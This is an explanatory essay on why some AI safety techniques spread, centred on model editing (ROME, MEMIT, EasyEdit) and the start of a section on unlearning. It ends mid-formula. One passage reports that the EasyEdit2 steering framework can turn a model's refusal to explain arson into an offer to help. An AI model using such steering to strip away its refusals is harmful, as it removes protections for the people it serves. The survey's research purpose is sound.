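# AI Safety Techniques Released With Code and Without It: Which Ones Spread, and Why

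## What is being compared: forms of release, kinds of uptake and two explanations

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, and for detecting when they don't. Of the many that researchers publish, a few are used to train products that people use, some become standard in other researchers' experiments, and many go no further than the paper. One possible reason is that some techniques come with software that other people can quickly run, while others come only as a written description. The other obvious possibility is that the techniques that spread are the ones that have been shown to work.

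ROME and deliberative alignment, two techniques for language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), show how much the cases can differ. ROME changes a single fact stored in a model. Anyone with a large enough graphics card can run it through *EasyEdit*, a shared library in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put ten editing methods behind one interface. Their worked example takes about a dozen lines of code. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training steps and reports that the company used them on its o-series models, but it comes without training code or data. Which technique has spread further depends on what one counts. Deliberative alignment reached released models, though they were OpenAI's own, while ROME appears in other researchers'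 papers as a baseline that new methods try to outperform.

Some vocabulary from machine learning is unavoidable. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output; training is the process of adjusting them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned the reward. Preference training takes its signal from comparisons: a person picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. (In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model does the picking, guided by written principles.)

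### Forms of release

With a paper-only release, the user has to write the training program, find or make the data, and guess any settings the paper left out. To study deliberative alignment in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) built a version from an existing public set of labelled prompts, open reasoning models to write out the reasoning, and another open model to judge the results. Their version is therefore a reimplementation, and they published its code.

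Estimates of how many papers are released without code depend on the counting method. *Paper2Code* (2025) reports that 19.5 percent of papers across three large machine-learning conferences in 2024 had official code, but it counts only papers whose abstract links to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, so it must miss many. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a directory of official repositories. They looked up 382 papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) and hallucination (invented facts), and found an accessible repository for 44 percent.

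A partial release saves the user some of the work of gathering materials. Published prompts or data don't have to be made again. Published weights let an outsider test the finished model, but not produce another one by the same method. With a reference implementation, the authors' own working code, the remaining work is mostly installation and repair, which can still be substantial. Chu and colleagues had two doctoral researchers try to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or methods, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Of the 31 papers, 87 percent had an accessible repository, 68 percent had scripts that the testers could get to run, and only 39 percent had scripts that ran without any changes. The usual faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist on the tester's machine. Ordinary techniques probably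 do no better, since benchmarks are written for others to run. A study that records only whether a paper "has code" therefore groups software that works with software that takes a day to get running.

A toolkit spares users a different chore, learning how to use each method. Wang and colleagues thought it impractical to give users the editing methods directly, because the concepts take time to learn and the inputs and outputs differ between methods. Their library therefore has a single function that takes a description of the edit and returns the edited weights, whichever method is used.

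Training frameworks, the shared programs in which developers run reinforcement learning, do the same for training methods. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, sorts a method's place in a framework into tiers. Example recipes and experimental code sit outside the main program. Switches and selectable algorithms are inside it, and users can turn them on with one configuration change. A default is on in every run that keeps the standard settings, so users adopt it without effort and have to act to avoid it.

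These forms of release don't fit neatly on a single scale, because authors don't control all of them. Authors can release data or clean up their code whenever they like, but they cannot make their method a toolkit's default. The toolkit's maintainers decide what to include, and presumably they choose methods they expect people to want. A toolkit entry therefore makes a method easier for the next user to adopt, but it is also a case of uptake. If methods in toolkits turn out to be more widely used than methods outside them, some of that gap existed before anybody wrote the toolkit code.

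### Kinds of uptake

Citations are the easiest form of uptake to count, but they are the least direct evidence of use. Chu and colleagues fell back on citations per day because no central record exists of which benchmarks people run. A researcher can cite a technique in a list of related work, or to criticize it, without having installed it.

Much of the statistical evidence on whether releasing code helps a technique spread is about citations. *Position* (2026) compares accepted papers at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and finds that those with public code have more than twice as many citations on average, a correlation that it does not present as causal. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, cites a comparison by Goyal and colleagues that matched papers on other characteristics and found an advantage of about 20 percent. At the Brazilian conference,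 no robust advantage remained after a few outlying papers were removed. These studies cover different papers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that most of the doubling is due to something other than the code.

A method's use as a baseline is better evidence, because somebody had to run it. In a typical case, *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) compares a new editing method with ROME and its successor MEMIT, both run through EasyEdit. This shows that ROME is a familiar comparison and easy to run. But a baseline only needs to work once, at the scale of an experiment, and the person running it may hope it does badly.

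Inclusion in a training framework takes more commitment, because maintainers must keep the code working for other people. But Pan warns that inclusion does not mean use, and together the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models report the use of only 8 of the 13 reinforcement-learning methods that Pan found most widely included. Framework inclusion also applies only to some techniques. ROME edits a finished model, so its absence from a reinforcement-learning framework would not be evidence of low uptake.

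The nearest thing to public proof that developers have taken up a technique is a statement that they used it in a released model. Some statements are explicit. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety document for one of its models, names deliberative alignment. Others are too vague to link to a particular publication. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better resistance to jailbreaks than its predecessor's to "new robustness safety training techniques", which could describe the work in dozens of papers. Developers can also leave techniques out altogether. Pan notes that the report for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives no detail about which of the common methods its training used. The lack of a mention is therefore not evidence that a technique wasn't used. Even an explicit statement shows only that the technique was used somewhere in training,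 not how much it contributed.

Researchers routinely leave public evidence of uptake, such as citations and baselines, whereas developer uptake is visible when a company chooses to mention it. An investigator who simply counts public evidence will therefore find mostly researchers and may assume that everyone else adopts techniques the same way.

### Two explanations and what they predict

According to the packaging explanation, a technique spreads when it is easy to apply. According to the effectiveness explanation, it spreads when published evidence shows that it works under conditions close to real use. The two explanations lead to the same prediction in half of the possible cases.

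| | Strong evidence that it works | Weak evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Code released | Both explanations predict spread | Packaging predicts spread; effectiveness predicts neglect |
| No code released | Packaging predicts neglect; effectiveness predicts that others rebuild it and it spreads | Both explanations predict neglect |

The most informative cases are convenient techniques with poor evidence and inconvenient ones with good evidence. Both explanations predict that a well-tested technique with good software will be widely used, and that an untested one without software will not. Timing can also help distinguish them. If packaging explains uptake, more people should use a technique after a toolkit adds it, even with no new evidence about how well it works. If effectiveness explains uptake, use should rise after an independent test succeeds and fall after one fails, even if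 the software hasn't changed.

The explanations can both be partly true, and a crude model makes it clearer how. Suppose that a person adopts a technique when

p × b > c,

where p is the probability, in that person's judgement, that the technique will work for their purpose, b is what it would be worth to them if it did, and c is the cost of applying it. Evidence raises p and packaging lowers c. For a doctoral student choosing a fifth baseline for a paper, b is small, so a week of debugging will settle the matter whatever the evidence. For a company about to release a model to millions of people, b may be so large that a few weeks of an engineer's time hardly register, and the decision turns on p. This would lead one to expect research uptake to follow packaging and developer uptake to follow evidence. The model leaves out plenty (habit, fashion, a colleague who already knows the tool), but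 it does give a reason for keeping the two groups of users apart.

### Confounders

Who publishes a technique can affect how widely it is used. Among the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied, the citation record of the most prominent author had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citations per day. This strong association could reflect fame, better work by prominent people, or both, and Chu and colleagues do not claim to separate them. A large laboratory can also adopt its own inventions. OpenAI's use of deliberative alignment shows that the company was confident enough in the technique to train products with it, but not that the technique spread to anyone else. OpenAI didn't need to release code for this use, because the people who needed the code already had it.

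The cost c also includes computing power, which packaging can do little to reduce. Wang and colleagues found that ten ROME edits to a model with 7 billion weights took about three minutes and 31 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a university group can easily manage. Even perfect code for training an o-series model would be of little use to the same group. Techniques that run on modest hardware will get more research uptake for that reason alone, and their authors, often academics, may also be the keenest to publish code.

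A technique can also be convenient and effective but solve a problem that developers don't have. In Pan's survey of public discussion threads, no user reported trouble from sparse rewards (rewards that come too rarely for a model to learn from), although more of the new methods addressed that failure than any other on Pan's list. Users may have had the problem without naming it in public. Still, a well-packaged method with excellent results could go unused because nobody needs it, and an analyst who looked only at code and evidence would be unable to explain why.

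The most awkward confounder is that outsiders often need released code to test whether a technique works. Pathmanathan and Huang found that models trained with their version of deliberative alignment could still produce unsafe answers, and traced these to habits left over from the original model. Their procedure taught small models to imitate the reasoning of other, mostly larger models, whereas OpenAI started from its own reasoning model and used it to generate the training examples. The unsafe answers could therefore reflect a flaw in the technique or in the reconstruction, and outsiders cannot cleanly tell which without OpenAI's code and data.

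So the rows and columns of the table are not independent. Outside researchers test techniques that have public code and sometimes report unflattering results, while the evidence for a paper-only technique comes largely from the organisation that invented it. The paper-only technique may then look stronger merely because fewer people have been able to find fault with it. Selection also works in the other direction, since authors who trust their results have less to fear from publishing the code. Even shared code does not guarantee comparable tests. Chu and colleagues warn that when every user has to patch a benchmark before it will run, users may end up running different benchmarks under the same name.

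### Usefulness and ease of use in earlier research

Researchers on office software asked much the same question decades ago. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed two six-item questionnaire scales, one for how useful people thought a program was and one for how easy they found it, and tested them in two studies with a total of 152 users and four programs. In one study, usefulness correlated with current use at 0.63 and ease of use at 0.45. In the other, the correlations with predicted future use were 0.85 and 0.59. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. Usefulness accounted for roughly 40 percent of the variation in current use and 72 percent in predicted future use, about twice the shares for ease of use (20 and 35 percent).

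Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use may act mainly through usefulness, because people who find a program easy get more out of it and therefore use it. This resembles the problem with released code, where convenience and evidence of merit arrive together. The parallel is limited because demonstrated effectiveness is narrower than what Davis measured. Davis recorded opinions of usefulness, which include whether the user needs the program at all. Davis also relied on users' reports of their own usage, a shortcoming that *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* later addressed by recording actual use of an email system.

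*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) gives the best-developed argument for ease as the explanation in machine learning itself. It draws on interviews with 23 participants and identifies three effects of free software on the field: standardisation, faster experimentation and the growth of online communities. Standardisation, the convergence of practitioners on one technology or technique, matters most for the spread of methods. A summary by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell gives the central example. TensorFlow, Google's framework for building neural networks, originally made users lay out a whole computation before running any of it. Facebook's PyTorch let them write it step by step, which was less efficient but much more intuitive. Practitioners moved to PyTorch, and TensorFlow eventually adopted the same style. By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for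 62 percent of publicly available paper implementations and TensorFlow for 7 percent.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that convenient tools influence which problems researchers choose, and have drawn work towards deep learning for reasons apart from its scientific merit. They compare PyTorch, where a web search resolves most difficulties, with FastDownward, the leading tool for automated planning, which users must configure by hand and whose bugs they have to take to a specialist forum. Their explanation is plausible but, as they acknowledge, hard to test, because nobody can rerun the last decade with equal engineering effort behind the alternatives. All of their interviewees used one of the dominant deep-learning frameworks, so the sample did not include people whom inconvenience had driven elsewhere.

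This need not contradict Davis. PyTorch and TensorFlow did nearly the same job, and when two tools are about equally useful, the choice between them depends mostly on ease of use. For safety techniques, that would mean packaging matters most among close substitutes, such as two methods for editing the same fact, and less when a technique does something no other can.

In 2007, before the current interest in AI safety, a group of researchers called the lack of open implementations a major obstacle to scientific progress. Brookings' *Five ways that open source software shapes AI policy* quotes the complaint as one that is hard to imagine today, now that open AI tools for scientific discovery are plentiful. It also urges policymakers to consider investing in open-source software for ethical AI. A reader who replied to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's post applied the idea to alignment, arguing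 that more people will use safety techniques if they are built into popular libraries, because making a system safe will then take less extra effort. The reader's example was TRL, a library for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a form of preference training. The same reader knew of no open implementation of a published method for using one language model to find another's failures. TRL is a slightly awkward model for the plan because, as the reader conceded, the training it makes easy can improve safety but can also contribute to dangerous capabilities. Developers therefore have reasons to want it that are unrelated to safety, and a technique that only makes a model safer would have to spread without those reasons.

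## Model editing: ROME, MEMIT and the EasyEdit toolkit

Developers have commercial reasons to want model editing, apart from any interest in safety. A language model's knowledge stops with its training data, and training the model again to correct a few facts is expensive. Editing promises to change a single fact by adjusting a small part of the weights, in seconds or minutes, while the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. The documentation of EasyEdit, the shared library of editing methods, uses a change of US president as its standard example. It also proposes erasing a private phone number and making a model resist malicious prompts, and uses like these are why editing counts as a safety technique. (Some researchers also use editing methods for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model.)

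Researchers mostly judge an edit on reliability, generalization and locality. An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. It generalizes if the model still gives that answer when the question is rephrased, and it is local if the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Doing well on all three is hard because a change strong enough to work on rephrased questions can easily alter neighbouring facts too.

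### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) mainly to test a theory about where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The MLP contains two matrices of weights. According to the theory, the MLPs in the middle layers work like lookup tables. The first matrix turns a subject, such as the Space Needle, into a list of numbers called the key. The second turns the key into another list, the value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject.

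The support for this theory came from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time from the clean run, to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position the MLPs contributed far more than attention did.

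If the theory is right, changing what one MLP returns for the Space Needle should make the model say it is in another city. To change the city to Paris, ROME first computes the key. It places each of about 50 short random texts before the subject's name, records the output of the MLP's first matrix at the last token of the name, and averages the results to make the key less dependent on any one context.

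Next, without yet changing any weights, ROME uses optimisation to find the value, a list of numbers that makes the model produce "Paris" when that list replaces the MLP's usual output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step writes the new pair into the second matrix. If W is that matrix, k the key and v the new value, the edited matrix is

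Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The term v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the one the layer currently returns. C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is there to limit interference with other stored facts. The denominator is a number that scales the change. It cancels when the edited matrix multiplies k, leaving Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now returns the Paris value for the Space Needle. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

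To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrased versions and questions about similar subjects. Their overall score combines three percentages: how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, how often this held for rephrased prompts, and how often similar subjects kept their correct answers. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL and 91.5 on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The next-best method, fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move, scored 66.9 and 68.7. Without the cap, fine-tuning inserted every fact into GPT-J but left only about 10 percent of the facts about similar subjects intact.

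These results are good, given ROME's modest aims. Meng and colleagues describe it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and say it is "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris won't necessarily name it when asked for a landmark in Paris.

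MEMIT, which Meng and others published later in 2022, extends the approach to many facts at once. It calculates a separate change for each fact and then combines the changes into a single update.

### From the authors' code to a toolkit

Meng and colleagues published ROME's code, the CounterFact data and a demonstration notebook with the paper, so anyone who wanted to try the method could start from a reference implementation.

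A group at Zhejiang University followed with EasyEdit in July 2023. Besides the common interface, it supplies a settings file for each combination of method and model, which specifies, among other things, the layer to change. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL using the toolkit's default layer, so it didn't need to repeat the causal tracing that had led to ROME.

The toolkit also has built-in scoring and a setting that determines whether each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model or adds to earlier edits. Both features mattered because researchers who adopted the toolkit's methods could also adopt its way of testing them.

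Some inventors of editing methods helped with EasyEdit. Wang and colleagues thank Tom Hartvigsen, who led the work on a method called GRACE, for contributing to the implementation, and the team behind another method, PMET, for technical support. They also thank the developers of the ROME library. The maintainers kept adding methods, including GRACE in December 2023, PMET in January 2024 and AlphaEdit in October 2024. Helping with the toolkit is an easy way for inventors to get their methods in front of people who need baselines.

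In April 2025 the same group released *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for steering a model while it runs, without changing its weights. One of the main methods, contrastive activation addition, runs the model on pairs of examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. It then averages the differences between the model's internal states within each pair to produce a steering vector. Adding this vector to the internal states during later runs pushes the output towards the wanted behaviour, and a multiplier sets the strength of the effect. Users can remove the vector at any time, whereas a ROME edit stays in the weights.

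The reported effects are moderate. Xu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, contrastive activation addition raised the share of outputs below a toxicity threshold from 58 percent to 65 percent. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, LM-Steer raised it from 58 percent to 73 percent but made the outputs somewhat less fluent. The framework can also make a model less safe. In one of the paper's demonstrations, it turns a model's refusal to explain arson into an offer to help.

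### An error in the released code

For about two years, ROME's released code implemented a slightly different method from the one in the paper. This usually made little difference, but with certain facts, a single edit broke the model, which might then repeat one word endlessly and lose the ability to do other tasks. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) looked for the cause in ROME's mathematics, found nothing wrong there, and then examined the code.

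The formula needs the same key everywhere, namely the average over the random texts. The code used that average in some places and the key from the bare prompt, without any text in front, in others. With k° for the bare key, the change that the code actually made to W was

(v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk°).

The denominator now contains two different keys. If the keys are similar, the denominator has an ordinary size and the edit goes roughly as planned. If they aren't, the denominator can fall close to zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous change to the weights.

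This error was easy to miss because the denominator still cancels when the new matrix is multiplied by k°, so the layer returns exactly v for the bare prompt. The edit therefore passes a test that checks only whether it worked. Gupta and colleagues compared the released code with a corrected version, r-ROME, on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, first using a fresh copy of the model for each edit and then making all the edits in sequence to the same copy.

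| Test on GPT-J | Released code | r-ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Separate edits, overall score | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Sequential edits, overall score | 57.5 | 80.2 |
| Sequential: new answer more probable than old (%) | 62.4 | 97.9 |
| Sequential: same test, rephrased prompt (%) | 59.1 | 96.2 |
| Sequential: neighbouring facts intact (%) | 52.1 | 59.5 |

When edits were made separately, the error lowered GPT-J's score by about three points and had no effect on GPT-2 XL's. When they were made in sequence, one bad edit spoiled all the others. r-ROME repaired only part of this damage. Models edited with it retained nearly all the new facts but still got about 40 percent of neighbouring facts wrong, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model's general abilities continue to decline as edits accumulate.

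Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same cause in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. They split the update into its numerator and denominator. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.6 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for those whose edits made the model collapse, while the numerators differed much less. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was about 69 before editing and reached 26,085 after the worst collapse, compared with 71 in the worst case with consistent keys.

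The same study explains why only some facts caused collapse when edited. In nearly all the collapses of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the first token has no earlier token to draw on, and its internal representation is unlike any other token's. Placing random text before the subject gives it an ordinary key. The averaged key is then very different from the bare key, which causes the code to fail. Later models such as Llama 3 avoid the problem by accident because they insert a special token at the start of every input.

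Using consistent keys prevented the collapses but did not make those edits work. On the facts whose edits had caused collapses, the corrected method inserted the new answer only 5 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 31 percent in GPT-J. Success rose to 100 percent in both models when the experimenters also put random text in front of the test prompts, but it is impractical to expect ordinary users to do that. Such facts are rare enough that they hardly affect the averages reported for r-ROME.

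Toolkits can pass such errors on to people who have never seen the original code. In November 2024 EasyEdit's maintainers announced that they had fixed computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT and updated their published results, which improved. They did not say in the announcement whether these bugs included the mixed keys. In January 2024 they had also fixed errors in the toolkit's evaluation of MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict weight changes. *CounterMoral* left MEND out after it performed unexpectedly badly, citing a suspected implementation error in the library. Such a bug can lead researchers to reject a method that might work well if implemented correctly.

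It is less clear whether packaging made matters worse overall. A researcher who rebuilt ROME from the paper might have used consistent keys and avoided the problem, but might equally have made a different mistake that nobody else would find. Because so many people ran the same code, several groups ran into the same collapses, and two of them could trace the cause to particular terms in the program.

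### Tests closer to real use

Even after the code was corrected, it was unclear whether edited models would answer ordinary questions correctly. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets, edited models to correct their wrong answers, and then asked the questions again. In an initial test on Llama 2, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 61 percent, ROME 59 percent, MEMIT 55 percent and GRACE 1 percent.

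The new questions were somewhat harder, but most of the gap came from the scoring. When Yang and colleagues scored the same CounterFact edits both ways, the average across three models fell from 96.5 percent with the older method to 55.7 percent with the newer one. Two scoring habits in particular made the older results look better than they were.

One was teacher forcing. A model normally writes an answer one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can throw off the rest. Under teacher forcing, the test program supplies the correct earlier tokens. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the program marks that token wrong, replaces it with "Wilhelm" and asks for the next one, so the model can still get most of the marks. Teacher forcing is useful in training, but users don't supply the correct answer when they ask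 a question.

The other habit was to cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". That reply matches the target, "April 1st", exactly once it is cut to the same length. Other edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, or continued with irrelevant claims.

Experiments on Llama 3 measured the effects of teacher forcing and the output cut-off separately. In prompts that included ordinary task instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's success from 93 percent to 85 percent. Letting the model stop by itself, with another language model as the judge, lowered it from 78 percent to 56 percent. The cut-off had a larger effect than teacher forcing for four of the five methods compared. In some of those failures, the model arguably learned the fact but didn't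 stop after stating it. A developer might be able to trim the output with other software, but the extra text would still be a problem for a user who received the whole reply.

The results were much worse when edits accumulated. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success across the methods and models was about 10 percent. Fine-tuning one layer did best by far, at 40.5 percent. ROME succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, even though the experiments used the corrected version, r-ROME. MEMIT worked better when given all 1,000 facts in one batch, as it was designed to be used, than when they were added gradually, but no method reached 30 percent in the batch experiments.

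These figures seem to conflict with r-ROME's score of 80.2 after 5,000 edits, but the two studies used different models, different questions and very different standards for success. Gupta and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer had become more probable than the old one. A badly damaged model can meet that standard even when a third answer, or nonsense, is more probable than either. *The Mirage of Model Editing* required the model to produce the right answer, which is much closer to what someone correcting a deployed model would need.

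Yang and colleagues ran all six methods through EasyEdit, so the toolkit that had helped editing spread also made it easy to show how poorly editing worked. In March 2025 EasyEdit added the stricter scoring, contributed by the critique's lead author, and kept the original teacher-forced version. Users can now easily run either the realistic test or the original, which overstates how well editing works.

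Researchers were less likely to re-examine methods outside the toolkit. EasyEdit's documentation lists three that it leaves out for compatibility reasons: T-Patcher and CaliNet, which add new neurons to a model, and KE, which trains a network to predict weight changes. The exclusion may not always have applied, because Wang and colleagues gave timings for KE in their table of methods, although they left it out of their accuracy results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* cites all three but tests none of them, which fits the packaging explanation. But KE had already scored only 52.2 on GPT-2 XL, compared with 89.2 for ROME, and the toolkit contained MEND, a later method of the same type. Researchers therefore had a reason to skip KE even if it had been easy to run.

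### The baseline that looked weak

Ordinary fine-tuning did surprisingly well in those tests given its poor reputation, much of which came from shared code. In their own comparison, Wang and colleagues used FT-L, a fine-tuning baseline from the work on ROME. It succeeded on 57 percent of edits to Llama 2, against 92 percent for ROME, and they concluded that fine-tuning under a limit on weight changes was not an effective way to edit. But FT-L trains the model on only the last token of the new answer, which is a severe handicap when the answer is several tokens long.

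In March 2024, after a user raised the matter on GitHub, EasyEdit added a better version, FT-M, which trains on the whole answer. In EasyEdit's current results for one set of false facts, FT-M succeeds 100 percent of the time, ROME 99 percent and FT-L 45 percent. Although FT-M is a fairly ordinary technique and ROME a specialised one, FT-M also leaves more unrelated answers unchanged (77 percent, against 52 percent for ROME).

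The order of training also handicapped fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that existing code trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. Fine-tuning normally passes through the whole set several times. When they divided 1,000 facts into five groups and trained Llama 3 on them one fact at a time, it retained 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With repeated passes through the full set, it retained at least 97 percent of every group.

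Changing only the order raised FT-M's success rate on Llama 3 from 75.3 percent to 99.7 percent on ZsRE, a standard set of questions. AdaLoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, went from 3.8 percent to 90.5 percent. FT-L stayed at zero because it trains on a single token, and repetition does not make up for that.

The new order did not fully protect the model's other abilities. Its average score on general tests fell from about 57 percent before editing to 39 percent after FT-M with the new order. Yang and colleagues then trained on several facts at a time and searched for the best part of each model to change, a method they called LocFT-BF. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3, LocFT-BF had a success rate of 99 percent on ZsRE, compared with 67 percent for the best competing method, and general abilities were almost unchanged. After 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-weight version of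 Qwen2.5, the success rate was 99.8 percent and general ability fell by about two points, but success on rephrased questions was only 57.6 percent.

The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning. Many editing methods are designed to add facts as they arrive without revisiting old ones, whereas LocFT-BF trains on all of them repeatedly. A service using it with a steady flow of corrections would need to keep every past edit and train on the whole collection again. Yang and colleagues reply that this training takes little compute and that corrections rarely arrive strictly one by one. That seems reasonable for most developers, who could save up a week's corrections and apply them together. However, Yang and colleagues are both criticising the old baseline and promoting a new method, so a test by researchers with no stake in LocFT-BF would be valuable. Wanli Yang is also the lead author of both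 *The Mirage of Model Editing* and the independent account of ROME's collapse, so much of the critical evidence about editing comes from one group.

In the search for the best place to train, fine-tuning almost any component in almost any layer could insert the facts. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind ROME, that editing works because it targets the place where a fact is stored. The choice of layer mainly affected how well the model handled rephrased questions and kept its other abilities.

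### Who uses model editing

Interest in the toolkit continued to grow after these critiques. Between July 2024 and February 2026, EasyEdit's GitHub stars rose from 1,610 to 2,723 and its forks from 196 to 344, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a personal copy of the code, so neither proves that anyone ran it. The project's discussion pages are better evidence of use, because people usually ask for help with software they are trying to use. The pages held 439 reported issues from 211 people, and the maintainers had labelled 291 of the issues as questions.

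Two installable packages for EasyEdit2 had 32 downloads between them in a month, and no other registered package depended on them. Both are early development versions, and users can get the code directly from GitHub, so the download count probably understates use. Still, the figures suggest few people had built EasyEdit2 into other software.

Interest did not fall, at least by these measures, after *The Mirage of Model Editing* appeared in early 2025, and 24 people contributed changes to EasyEdit over roughly the following year. This might suggest that evidence of effectiveness doesn't control uptake, but EasyEdit also added steering methods within weeks of adding the stricter scoring, and new users may have come for those. It also added newer editing methods, which might prove better than the six in the critique. The totals don't show how many users still trust ROME and how many want to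 steer a model or beat ROME in a paper.

Published experiments show that many researchers use ROME for the purpose Meng and colleagues had in mind, which was to study models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used it to test whether causal tracing identifies the right layers to edit, and reported surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapted ROME to Mamba, a model with a different internal design from the GPT family. This meant working out which of Mamba's matrices could serve as the lookup table and trying the edit on several. That took more effort than calling a function in a toolkit, so convenience can't be the whole reason for ROME's popularity among researchers.

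Failures in sequential editing hardly matter to a researcher who wants to know what one matrix does, because the researcher can make a single edit, look at the result and discard the model. The evidence for ROME is therefore fairly good for laboratory use, which is mostly what a count of papers using ROME reflects, but poor for maintaining a working product.

Use by developers is much harder to establish. The experiments described here all used open-weight models, and none describes how a developer prepared a model for release. Researchers at Baidu, which builds language models, co-authored both *The Mirage of Model Editing* and the earlier study of ROME's collapse, so at least one developer knows the limitations first-hand. Their involvement is evidence that Baidu is interested in the problem, but not that it uses model editing in a product.

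It is unclear whether any developer has used ROME or MEMIT in a released model. A developer that had corrected a few facts would have little reason to mention it. Even a thorough search of published system cards and technical reports could miss a case because of its wording, since a company that trained a single layer on a batch of corrections, as LocFT-BF does, might well just call this fine-tuning.

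## Unlearning: from scattered code to OpenUnlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove material from a model entirely, whereas model editing replaces one answer with another. The material might be a private address, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The surest way to remove it is to train a new model from scratch on everything else, but that costs too much to repeat for every deletion request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model, usually through a short round of extra training.

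The forget set contains the examples the model should unlearn. The retain set contains separate material on which the model should perform as well as before, and many methods train on it to limit the damage. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) defines success as removing the influence that comes only from the forget set while keeping the model useful for other tasks. It compares the unlearned model with a retain model, trained the same way but without the forget set.

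The three most widely used unlearning benchmarks are TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to remove some. Because these authors don't appear in the model's earlier training data, it is easy to make a retain model for comparison. MUSE applies the same idea to news articles and the Harry Potter books. WMDP, the most concerned with safety, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It starts from ordinary models that picked up this knowledge in their original training. Nobody has a list of the documents it came from, so there is no retain model to compare with.

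### How NPO and RMU work

The crudest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the text to be forgotten (the forget set) less probable instead of more. The objective has no built-in stopping point, so the model can end up producing gibberish.

NPO (negative preference optimization) adds a brake by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original gave to it. In a simplified but equivalent form, NPO minimises

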